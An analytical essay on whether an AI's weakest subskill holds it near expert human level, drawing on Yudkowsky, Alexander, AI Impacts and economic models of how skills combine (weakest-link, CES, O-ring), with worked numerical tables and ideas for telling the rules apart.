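# Does the weakest subskill cap AI near expert human level?

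## Why AI might slow down near human level

Many tasks used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people, such as playing chess, driving a car or doing scientific research, draw on several abilities at once. AI systems are often far better than people at some of these abilities and worse at others. One hypothesis holds that the weakest ability sets the overall level of performance, so AI stays near the level of human experts as long as it has one serious weakness. This hypothesis matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the breadth of human ability determines how much time lies between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten human existence.

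### A short distance and a slow crossing

The case for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly starts from a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008) observed in *My Childhood Role Model* that people usually treat the "village idiot" and Einstein as the two ends of the intelligence scale. He drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two side by side. He placed those two together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may also have some minor genetic adjustments. Either man's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's than from the other man's.

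Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, worked out what the essay implied about timing in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex. On this view, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had once thought that the history of the board game Go supported this view. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. According to Alexander, no program had beaten a professional on even terms as late as September 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

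In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked at longer records and found the opposite. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, so AlphaGo's leap came at the end of a long period of improvement. Programs for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* went from the level of the lower champions to beyond the best in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least a decade. Most of these cases are games, and Grace acknowledged that they could all be exceptions. Machines took years rather than decades to cross the human range in arithmetic and some narrow perceptual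 tasks. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would spend in this range, but noted that it had spent less than 7% of the field's 75 years there.

The chess figures use Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength that Arpad Elo devised. Only the gap between two ratings matters, and it predicts the average score per game that each player should expect against the other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. In the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), equal players each have an expected score of 0.50, while a 200-point gap gives the stronger player 0.76 and the weaker 0.24. With that gap, the stronger player might win 60, draw 32 and lose 8 of a hundred games. A widely used formula gives nearly the same figures by setting the expected score of a player with a D-point advantage at 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). After a game, a player's rating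 changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a fixed factor. FIDE sets that factor at 20 for most established players below 2400, so they gain 10 points for beating an equal.

AI Impacts puts chess beginners at an Elo rating of around 800 and the world champion at 2800, so people span about ten steps of 200 points. A 200-point gap between two players predicts the same score anywhere on the scale, but each step may not take programmers the same effort. The scale also has no fixed top, so a program can keep gaining points after it passes every human, as long as it has opponents strong enough to test it.

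### Measuring tasks instead of minds

Yudkowsky's diagram and the naive scale he criticizes with it both put every mind on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that plotting exponential growth in intelligence depends on this assumption, because the plot needs an axis that already ranks intelligences. The usual line uses humans as the benchmark, and a system that excels at a few things counts as subhuman "narrow AI" however well it does them. Comparing performance on one task at a time doesn't require such a line, only a way to measure performance on that task.

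Driving is a *composite task*, meaning one that needs several distinct subskills. A *subskill* is an ability that the task draws on and that a tester can measure separately, such as judging distances, reacting fast, finding the way, or coping with ice. The *human range* in driving runs from a learner in their first lesson to the best driver alive. *Expert level* is the performance of skilled professionals, such as experienced taxi drivers. A system's *skill profile* is its level in each subskill compared with a human expert's. A self-driving car might brake sooner than any taxi driver and never get lost, but handle ice like a learner. Its accident rate could equal that of a middling human driver with a very different skill profile.

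### Alexander's explanations

Alexander considered several explanations for why the programs needed decades to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's if the two have nearly the same brain. The first explanation came from Grace.

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) attributes the spread in human intelligence to harmful mutations. Each generation brings new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so any population contains people whose brains fall short of the common design by varying amounts. The size of the spread depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence, not on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the design. Grace compares this to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but differ enormously in speed. The owner, who is also building a car, should not conclude that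 it will soon be as fast as the others once it reaches two miles an hour. A rocket car slowed to that speed by a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon of tinkering, because nearly all the design work is already in it, while the first home-built car to go that fast is two centuries of work away from the same result.

A reader objected that computers might quickly become better copies of one design, as healthy brains are better copies than damaged ones. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that with so much effort going into the field, it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This seems right for a mature program, but less clearly so for a new, untuned method. Alexander objected that mutations may explain the spread among people, but the distance from a mouse to an average person still looks immeasurably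 greater than the distance from that person to Einstein. Grace's argument shows that similar brains don't imply a short engineering step, but it gives no reason to expect a long one, so the four decades in chess still need an explanation.

The human range in chess may be wide because brains are not built for chess, and people differ in how much of their brain they can apply to it. A brain solves hard problems of motion when a person catches a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer on which her parents allow only Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may be in her position, while masters, who often report just "seeing" patterns on the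 board, may use more of their brain's computing power. Driving is a counterexample, because brains evolved to recognise objects and move among them, yet in Alexander's impression in 2017, self-driving cars had stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander got the idea about the weakest subskill from self-driving cars. They were already much better than people at split-second reactions and at not getting lost, but much worse at adapting to odd conditions such as ice or animals running into the street. So perhaps computers spend little time at a general human level, and are instead superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. Chess had a similar period. Long after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, people could still find "anti-computer" strategies, and teams of a human and a computer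 played better than either alone.

Alexander thought this was no doubt true but unsatisfying, since it left open why the average of subskills far above and far below human level should land in the human range so often. Uneven subskills also slow a system's passage through that range only under some further condition, for example if the weak subskill improves more slowly than the strong one did, or if the strong one has nothing left to gain. Suppose people score between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a system has one subskill at 70 and another at 10, for an average of 40. If each subskill gains two points a year, the average reaches 60 after ten years, just as it would if both had started at 40. If the weaker subskill alone determined the result, the system would enter the human range fifteen years later but still cross it in ten.

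Several readers of Slate Star Codex answered that people and machines seem close in ability because of selection. People hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody stages a match in compiling spreadsheets. Nobody graphs the progress of calculating machines toward the best human calculators either, because the machines passed them so quickly that the profession disappeared. Selection explains well why the two so often turn out to be close, but it explains less well why they stay close for so long. As another reader noted, chess programs spent decades within the range of human players. Selection can still exaggerate the pattern, since at any given time machines are more likely to be partway through the human range on tasks where that range is wide.

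The remaining possibility is that the human range is wide and Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong. Alexander imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that got to 20 in five years and kept up that pace would need another 45 years to reach 200, and its AI would be within the human range for most of that time. Alexander looked for support in brain size, which he rightly called a very weak proxy. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains is therefore close to the gap between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's.

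Evidence from performance is somewhat better. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also cites one session of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in which a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts notes that such gaps may be due as much to training as to underlying ability. A later answer in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* combines a wide human range with Grace's point about mutations. On this view, peak human ability is far above that of most machine learning systems, and most people fall short of the peak because damaging a brain is much easier than improving one.

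A wide range of human ability best fits AI's slow crossings of that range, and Alexander ended up leaning towards this view, though it shocked him. If evolution got from chimpanzees to humans so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. But each improvement to existing chess engines and self-driving cars took a lot of work.

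### Three questions, and other causes of a slowdown

Arguments about human level tend to merge three questions: whether progress slows near expert level, whether the weakest subskill causes the slowdown, and whether a system that resembled a person would get past that level faster. Grace's records are mostly evidence about a fourth question, how wide the range of human skill is. A program that steadily gains 40 Elo points a year takes fifty years to go from 800 to 2800, even though it never slows down. Showing a slowdown requires comparing the pace near expert level with the pace before and after it.

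Even if AI did slow down near human level, the slowdown alone would not show why. One possible cause is the weakest-link rule, the assumption that a system's lowest subskill equals or tightly limits its overall performance. But this rule gives no particular reason for the limit to fall at expert level, since a weak subskill could stop a system far below the experts or well above them. Whether the system has a human-like design, meaning a skill profile close to a person's, is a separate question. Such a system would have no glaring weakness to repair, but it would also lack the great strengths that might make up for one. A system can also learn in a human-like way and still end up with a skill profile very unlike a person's.

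One rival explanation for the slowdown is that AI learns from human-made data. Readers of Alexander's essay pointed out that grandmasters had tuned the parameters of chess engines by hand, and that AlphaGo began by learning to predict human experts' moves. A system that learns from people has plenty of examples up to their level and few or none beyond it. If this causes the slowdown, progress should slow near the level of the people who supplied the examples, and the slowdown should fade when a system can produce its own. If the weakest subskill is the limit instead, more or better data would help only as far as it improved that subskill.

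Tests can also make AI progress appear to slow when it hasn't. On an exam where experts average 90%, a system that matches them can gain only ten more points, however capable it becomes. If experts wrote the answer key, an answer better than theirs may even be marked wrong. This apparent slowdown should disappear on a harder exam or on an open-ended scale such as Elo.

Progress might also slow because people lose interest. Once a machine has beaten the champion, sponsors have less reason to pay for further improvement, and researchers may move to problems where people still do better. This slowdown would come after the machine had passed the experts, not as it reached their level, and it would be smallest in fields such as driving, where every further drop in accidents is still worth money.

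## How subskills combine into performance on the whole task

The weakest-link rule is one of several possible rules for how subskills combine. Which rule applies to a task determines whether one serious weakness keeps an AI below the experts, slows its progress after it has passed them, or hardly matters. An example with four equally weighted subskills shows how much the rules differ. A human expert scores 1 on each subskill. An AI is ten times as good as the expert on three of them, scoring 10, and half as good on the fourth, scoring 0.5.

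### From the minimum to the maximum

Suppose an AI processes insurance claims in four stages, and its score on each stage is its speed relative to an expert's. If each stage has its own station and all four work at once, as on an assembly line, the slowest station determines the output. Experts who take two hours per stage would finish a claim every two hours, while the AI, whose slowest stage takes four hours, finishes one every four. The AI's score on the whole task is therefore 0.5, the minimum of its four stage scores, and speeding up any other station would not raise it.

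The result is different if one worker takes each claim through the four stages in turn. The expert then needs eight hours in all. The AI needs 12 minutes for each of the three fast stages and four hours for the slow one, a total of 4.6 hours, so it works about 1.7 times as fast as the expert. This figure is the harmonic mean of the AI's relative speeds on the four stages, 4 / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/0.5). The slow stage takes 87% of the AI's time, but the AI saves more time on the other three than it loses on that one. This is an example of offsetting, in which a strong subskill makes up for a weak one. Psychologists call a task that allows it compensatory.

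Some tasks let strong subskills make up for more of the weakness in others. In an exam with four equally weighted papers and no highest mark, the overall score is the average, so the AI gets about 7.6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, gives about 4.7. Strong subskills compensate most when the overall score is the maximum of the subskill scores. For example, a mathematician who can prove a theorem by algebra or by geometry needs only the better of the two methods. On a task where any one of the four subskills is enough, the AI scores 10.

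The economist Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, covers all these rules with one formula, the power mean. With scores x1 to x4, and weights w1 to w4 that add up to one, it reads:

whole = (w1·x1^η + w2·x2^η + w3·x3^η + w4·x4^η)^(1/η)

The lower the exponent η, the more the low scores count. Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a buyer shifts the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. In this formula the elasticity is 1 / (1 − η) whatever the scores are, which is why it is called the constant-elasticity formula. The elasticity is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and one for the geometric mean. When it is below one, a scarce input limits the whole however plentiful the others become.

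| Rule | Exponent η | The AI's level (expert = 1) | Level if the three strong subskills become infinite | Level if only the weak subskill rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity 0.5 (harmonic mean) | −1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.7 | no limit | 5.6 |
| Average | 1 | 7.6 | no limit | 7.8 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 10 | no limit | 10 |

These results also depend on the scale. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point advantage has ten times the opponent's expected score, and a player with half the opponent's expected score is about 120 points behind. If an AI's four subskills are 400, 400, 400 and −120 points relative to the expert, their average is 270 points, which converts back to 4.7 times the expert's level. An average on a logarithmic scale is a geometric mean on an ordinary one, so a claim that a task "averages" its subskills means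 little unless it specifies the scale.

### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known formula for tasks in which one failure can ruin everything. It is named after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. In the model, a worker's skill q at a task is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time that reduces its value by 5%. Expected output is proportional to q1 × q2 × … × qn, where n is the number of tasks. If q halves in two tasks, expected output falls by 75%, regardless of how well the other tasks are done.

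Many jobs look like this. aleximas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat or a programmer whose code only partly works.

Because q cannot exceed 1, the product can never exceed the lowest q, as under the weakest-link rule. An AI with one weak subskill can still match or beat experts, however, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose an expert preserves 90% of the value in each of four subtasks, which leaves 66% overall. An AI that is flawless in three subtasks and half as good as the expert in the fourth preserves 45%, about two-thirds of the expert's result. If the subtasks are so hard that the expert preserves only half the value in each, the expert preserves 6% overall and the AI 25%. The two perform equally well when the expert preserves about 79% per subtask. A single severe weakness therefore holds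 an AI back most, relative to experts, in work where experts are nearly flawless.

Jones objected in an earlier paper, *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007), that multiplying raw skills exaggerates differences. If workers in a rich country always succeed and workers in a poor one succeed half the time, five tasks produce a 32-fold gap in output, and twenty tasks produce a gap of more than a million-fold. The geometric mean of the same skills gives a two-fold gap for any number of tasks. Both formulas fall to zero when any skill does, so they capture the Challenger disaster equally well. In the four-subskill example, the raw product is 500 and the geometric mean is 4.7. The raw product makes sense when the scores are chances of success or shares of value preserved, but those can't exceed 1, and the example uses scores of 10.

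### How high the cap is

Even if the three strong subskills in the example improve without limit, the overall level under an elasticity of 0.5 cannot exceed 2.0. In the insurance office, three stages would then take no time and the fourth would still take four hours, so the whole claim would take four hours, compared with the expert's eight. A weak subskill can therefore cap performance well above human level. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to describe how an unimproved part limits the overall speed-up.

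The cap depends on the weak subskill's weight, which is the share of the expert's time that the stage takes. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cap equals the weak subskill's score divided by its weight, here 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, or twice the expert's speed. If the weak stage took a tenth of the expert's time, the cap would be five times the expert's speed. If it took half, the AI could approach the expert's speed but never pass it.

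For any elasticity σ below one, the cap is the weak subskill's score times w^(−σ/(1−σ)), where w is its weight, and small changes in σ can change the cap a lot. With four equal weights and a weak score of 0.5, the cap is 0.91 times expert level at an elasticity of 0.3, exactly expert level at one-third, and 128 times expert level at 0.8. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the tasks that make up the US economy, based largely on estimates of how well machines replace labour. Those estimates are weak evidence of how subskills combine within one task. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an exponent of −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, for AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about 30 times, but that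 limit is still far above human level.

Jones and Tonetti's model adds up tasks without weights, so total output can be no larger than the output of the weakest task. With an elasticity of 0.5, an expert who scores 1 on all four subskills gets a total of 0.25. The AI's total can approach but not exceed 0.5, the score of its weakest subskill. That limit is twice the expert's total, which is consistent with the cap of 2.0.

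Choosing the weights is hard because a list of subskills doesn't show how often each one matters. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge made of safe two-metre spans and dangerous eight-metre spans in equal numbers. Half the spans are safe, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the dangerous ones. Doubling the number of supports halves every span and leaves that share unchanged. Gans is describing a user who encounters an AI's strong and weak areas on separate occasions, not subskills that combine within one task, but counting subskills can mislead in the same way. If the weak subskill had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.25, the cap in the earlier example would fall from 2.0 to about 0.6.

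A stage's weight also depends on who is doing the task. Suppose a trainee spends four hours on each of the first three stages of a claim and twenty on the fourth. The fourth stage has a weight of 62.5% for the trainee but 25% for the expert. An AI that needs four hours for that stage and no time for the others works twice as fast as the expert and eight times as fast as the trainee. Using the expert's weights to compare the AI with the trainee would give the wrong cap.

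### Measured profiles

*A Definition of AGI* shows how much the rule for combining subskill scores matters for real systems. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full breadth of human ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, with a proficient, well-educated adult as the standard. They write that an artificial mind, like an engine, "is ultimately constrained by its weakest components", but their overall score is an equally weighted average. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57% by this average, but would have scored zero if its weakest ability had set the result, because it scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

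Using almost the same scores, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calculated an overall score for GPT-5 of 58% with the average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. If a successor differed only in scoring 30% on the kind of memory GPT-5 lacks, the average would rise by three points, the geometric mean to about 55% and the harmonic mean to about 50%.

The 16% is not very meaningful because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati prefers a summary that averages over the exponents from −1 to 1. In support, he notes that GPT-5's 24% on this measure is close to the 18% that a stronger version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support because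 the designers of a test choose its difficulty, and the same model could have scored 5% on a harder version or 60% on an easier one.

Scores that stop at 100% also hide strengths that could offset a weakness. An AI that does arithmetic a million times faster than an adult gets the same 100% as one that only matches the adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten faculties and reporting where each system falls in the human distribution. This comparison helps identify weaknesses, and according to the paper, a system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle in at least some real situations. But percentiles have a ceiling too, so they can't show whether a strength far beyond the human range makes up for a weakness.

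### Progress over time

Each rule also predicts how performance on the whole task changes over time. For example, three subskills might start at an eighth of the expert's level and double every year, while the fourth stays at half the expert's level.

| Year | Three improving subskills | Minimum | Elasticity 0.5 | Geometric mean | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
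| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 8 |

Under the minimum, progress stops in year 2 and the AI stays at half the expert's level. With an elasticity of 0.5, the AI passes the expert in the fourth year, but its yearly growth drops from 60% in year 3 to 16% in year 6. Under the geometric mean, performance grows by 68% every year, even after it passes the expert's level. Under the average, growth speeds up because the stagnant subskill makes up a shrinking share of the total.

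The bend falls near expert level only because the example sets the weak subskill near that level. If that subskill were stuck at 5 instead of 0.5, the AI would pass the expert at almost full speed, then slow down as it neared a cap of 20. At 0.05, the AI would never exceed a fifth of the expert's level.

Performance on the whole task can jump after a plateau if the weakest subskill improves suddenly. If developers raise the fourth subskill to 8 in year 6, the whole goes from 0.5 to 8 under the minimum and from 1.7 to 8 under elasticity 0.5, but only from 6.1 to 8 under the average. The longer the weakness has lasted, the larger the jump, because the other subskills have kept improving. With two subskills stuck at 0.5, repairing the first raises the whole from about 0.9 to 1.7 under elasticity 0.5, and repairing the second raises it to 8. In the growth simulations of Jones and Tonetti, too,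 growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. If the weak subskill instead doubled every year, it would take four years to get from 0.5 to 8, and the whole would rise gradually with it.

Jumps can also come from how people use a system. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose product needs every step in a sequence. A person must check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, only the last needs checking. This saves a lot of checking if the AI is reliable at every step in the chain. Small improvements in the AI bring little while the firm keeps its old arrangement, but once the AI is good enough for a longer chain, the cheapest arrangement changes abruptly. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to take over neighbouring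 steps, which fits the model but doesn't show that productivity jumped. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also finds that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

### Repairing the weak subskill or going around it

Developers choose where to put their effort, so assuming that the fourth subskill stagnates is a simplification. In the original example with elasticity 0.5, doubling the weak subskill raises performance on the whole task by 77%, while doubling all three strong ones raises it by 7%. If performance is instead the average of the subskills, the same two changes raise it by 2% and 98%. So the more a weakness limits the whole, the stronger the reason to work on it. Jones shows that an economy that puts extra resources into its least productive activities behaves as if its elasticity were higher than it is. Similarly, if AI developers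 can find and fix the weakest subskill, progress will slow gradually instead of levelling off.

Developers may not be able to repair a weak subskill. Kremer notes that bottlenecks create high returns to the missing skill, but that markets may still fail to supply it when it depends on public goods such as electricity or policing. The equivalent for AI would be a subskill with no training data or no good test. Effort spent on a weak subskill can also come at the expense of others. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, derives this trade-off for a fixed training budget and finds that it weakens when the subskills share underlying structure. A weakness that lasts for years despite heavy investment is therefore either hard to repair or not worth repairing, and if it is not worth repairing, that would count against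 the weakest-link rule.

A system may also reach the goal by a route that skips the weak subskill. Its overall performance is then that of the better route, and each route has its own rule for combining subskills. Suppose the AI in the example can do the task with its three strong subskills alone, but so inefficiently that it performs at only a fifth of their level. This second route gives it 2, slightly more than the 1.7 it gets with all four subskills. If the strong subskills double, the second route gives 4, and it has no cap, while the direct route stays capped however strong those subskills become. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting each task have several procedures. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

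Hendrycks and colleagues call such detours in AI "capability contortions". Models that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of everything relevant each time, and models that misremember facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these detours brittle, because rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This brittleness is a good reason to doubt that the model has the missing ability, but a weaker reason to doubt its performance on shorter tasks, where the detour may work well.

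Some ways of working around a weak subskill only change the task. A self-driving taxi that handles ice like a learner could keep an excellent accident record by not driving in freezing weather, but it would no longer be doing a taxi driver's whole job. Making many attempts and keeping the best one does get around the weakness, as long as something can recognise the best one. Kremer's model excludes this by assuming that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. That assumption fails for an AI that can easily check its own results, as in much of programming.

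### Signs that tell the rules apart

A slowdown on a performance graph isn't enough to show how subskills combine, since limited data or a test with a ceiling could produce the same curve. Measuring the subskills as well as the whole task, or changing one subskill at a time, gives better evidence. Researchers who fit ability models to test scores look for some of the same patterns statistically.

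1. Let a human expert take over the AI's weakest subskill, and see how much the whole improves. In the example it doubles under the minimum, rises by 77% under elasticity 0.5 and barely moves under the average. No improvement at all suggests that the AI has another route.

2. Improve the strong subskills a great deal and leave the weak one alone. Under the minimum nothing happens. With an elasticity below one the gains shrink towards a cap, and the height of the cap gives information about the weight and the elasticity together. Steady gains point to the geometric mean or something more forgiving.

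3. Compare systems that have the same average but different profiles. If the average is the right rule, they perform equally well. If weak links matter, the more even system wins, and if one good route is enough, the more uneven one does. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, makes a similar point about jobs: two occupations can be equally exposed to AI on average and still fare differently, depending on whether the exposure is spread out or concentrated in a few tasks.

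4. Improve two subskills separately and then together. When subskills limit each other, the joint gain is usually larger than the two separate gains added up. Under the average it is exactly the sum.

5. Check the timing. A weak link should start to slow progress when the other subskills overtake it, wherever that happens relative to the experts, and progress should pick up again when the weak subskill improves. A slowdown that stays at expert level whatever the weak subskill does has some other cause.

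6. Follow the money. With an elasticity below one, an input that becomes very plentiful earns a smaller share of income. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power had exploded. This is evidence about the economy as a whole, where other changes could also have lowered the share. For a single task, the equivalent would be developers spending less and less of their budget on subskills that are already strong.

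## The argument that a human-like design would climb faster

People who expect a human-like AI to pass expert level faster than one with an alien mix of strengths give four reasons. Brains may gain more skill from extra hardware than existing programs do. A system with evenly matched subskills would pass the experts on all of them at once. A few underlying abilities may determine performance on most tasks, so AI would overtake people on many tasks together. Finally, brains may use a simple learning method that language models lack.

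"Human-like" means different things in these arguments. It refers to the skill profile in the argument about evenly matched subskills, and to how the system computes and learns in the arguments about hardware and a simple method. The argument about underlying abilities doesn't require a human-like design. "Faster" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system reaches expert level at an earlier date or that it improves more quickly once it gets there, and only the second shortens takeoff.

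### What extra hardware does for a brain

Grace estimated in 2015 that each doubling of hardware makes a chess program 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, while a doubling in size would make a human brain about 300 points stronger. To gain the 2,000 points that separate a beginner from the world champion, a program would need 33 to 67 doublings and a brain about seven. If hardware doubled every two years, that would take 67 to 133 years for the program and 13 for the brain. Chess programs took about four decades, so much of their improvement must have come from better software or faster growth in hardware.

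The figure for brains comes from differences among people. Grace's calculation uses the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For many human traits, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.

1. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. A brain that grows by 10% at a time doubles after 7.3 steps, so a doubling is worth about seven standard deviations.
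2. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about one-third. People who are one standard deviation above average in brain size are therefore, on average, a third of a standard deviation above average in intelligence. Seven standard deviations of brain size would bring about two of intelligence.
3. The 2,000-point range of chess players covers about seven standard deviations, so each is worth nearly 300 points. If two standard deviations of intelligence go with one of chess skill, doubling the brain adds about 300 points. Grace found the same figure in Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, which gives no justification for it.

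Without the rounding, the result is about 350 points. Grace describes the last step as intelligence accounting for half the variation in chess performance. In the usual statistical sense, that would mean a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the result would be about 490 points. All these figures put brains well ahead of chess programs, so the arithmetic is not the argument's main weakness.

The argument is weakest in assuming that enlarging a brain would have the same effect as being born with a larger one. A correlation of one-third means that brain size accounts for only a ninth of the variation in intelligence, and it doesn't show that size is the cause. The cause could be harmful mutations, Grace's own explanation of human differences, if they make a brain both smaller and less efficient. People with fewer of them would then have larger and better brains, but adding tissue to a damaged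 brain would not repair it. A doubling is also far beyond the differences among people. In the sample of 46 men that Alexander cited on Slate Star Codex, the largest brain was only 43% bigger than the smallest.

Doubling a chess program's hardware is also different from doubling the size of a person's brain. With twice the hardware, the same program looks further ahead, while a person with a larger brain has also had a childhood and years of practice in which to put the extra tissue to use. It would be fairer to compare the program with a person who gets twice as long to think, or the larger brain with a larger neural network trained from scratch.

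Grace called the correlations problematic but suggestive, and left open both whether human thinking scales better than existing algorithms and how much hardware matters compared with software. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds the objection that if extra hardware brings unusually large gains, developers will probably be using a lot of it before they reach human level. A sudden climb would then require a large stock of affordable hardware that had somehow not been useful before.

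*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a related argument, using Einstein as its example. It says he was only a bit better than the other best physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections, yet achieved much more. His brain didn't need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's, so small changes to the settings of a brain-like system might bring large gains. But Einstein was the best result among a great many people with different settings, and a developer would have to search for such settings. Scientific achievement may also exaggerate differences in ability, since whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit.

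### Even and uneven subskills

The simplest form of the argument from balance fails because balance can raise an AI's starting level without making it improve faster. Suppose a task needs two subskills, experts score 100 on each, and the lower score determines performance on the whole task. A balanced AI starts with scores of 60 and 60, and an uneven one with 140 and 20. If every subskill gains 10 points a year, the balanced AI reaches expert level in year 4 and the uneven one in year 8. But performance rises by 10 points a year for both, so each takes four years to get from 60 to 100.

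Developers might instead have 20 points a year to divide among the subskills as they choose. The balanced AI's developers must split them evenly, since raising one subskill alone would not raise overall skill, while the uneven AI's developers can put all 20 into the weak subskill.

| Year | Balanced, 10 points per subskill | Uneven, 10 points per subskill | Balanced, 20 points placed freely | Uneven, 20 points placed freely |
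|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 80 | 120 | 140 |
| 8 | 140 | 100 | 140 | 160 |

With free placement, both AIs reach expert level in year 4 because each starts 80 points short in total. The balanced AI is 40 points short on each subskill, while the uneven AI is 80 short on one and has a surplus of 40 on the other. When they reach expert level, the uneven AI is climbing twice as fast, and it continues at that rate until year 6, when its two subskills are level. Its surplus doesn't bring it to expert level any sooner, but it allows those two extra years of rapid climbing. The difference in speed grows with the number of subskills. With ten subskills and 100 points a year, a balanced AI gains 10 points a year, while one with a single weakness could gain 100 if concentrating so much effort on one subskill brought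 no diminishing returns.

This example also favours the balanced AI because it assumes that the weakest subskill determines the result. If the average determined it instead, the uneven AI would start at 80 and, gaining 10 points a year on each subskill, would pass the experts in year 2.

The claim does hold if uneven systems are uneven because their subskills improve at different rates. Suppose the uneven AI reached 140 and 20 by gaining 14 points a year on one subskill and 2 on the other for ten years, while the balanced AI gained 6 a year on each. If those rates continue, the balanced AI goes from 60 to 100 in under seven years, while the uneven AI's weaker subskill takes twenty years to gain the same 40 points. The uneven AI gains more in total, 16 points a year against 12, but most of the gain is in the subskill that doesn't limit its performance.

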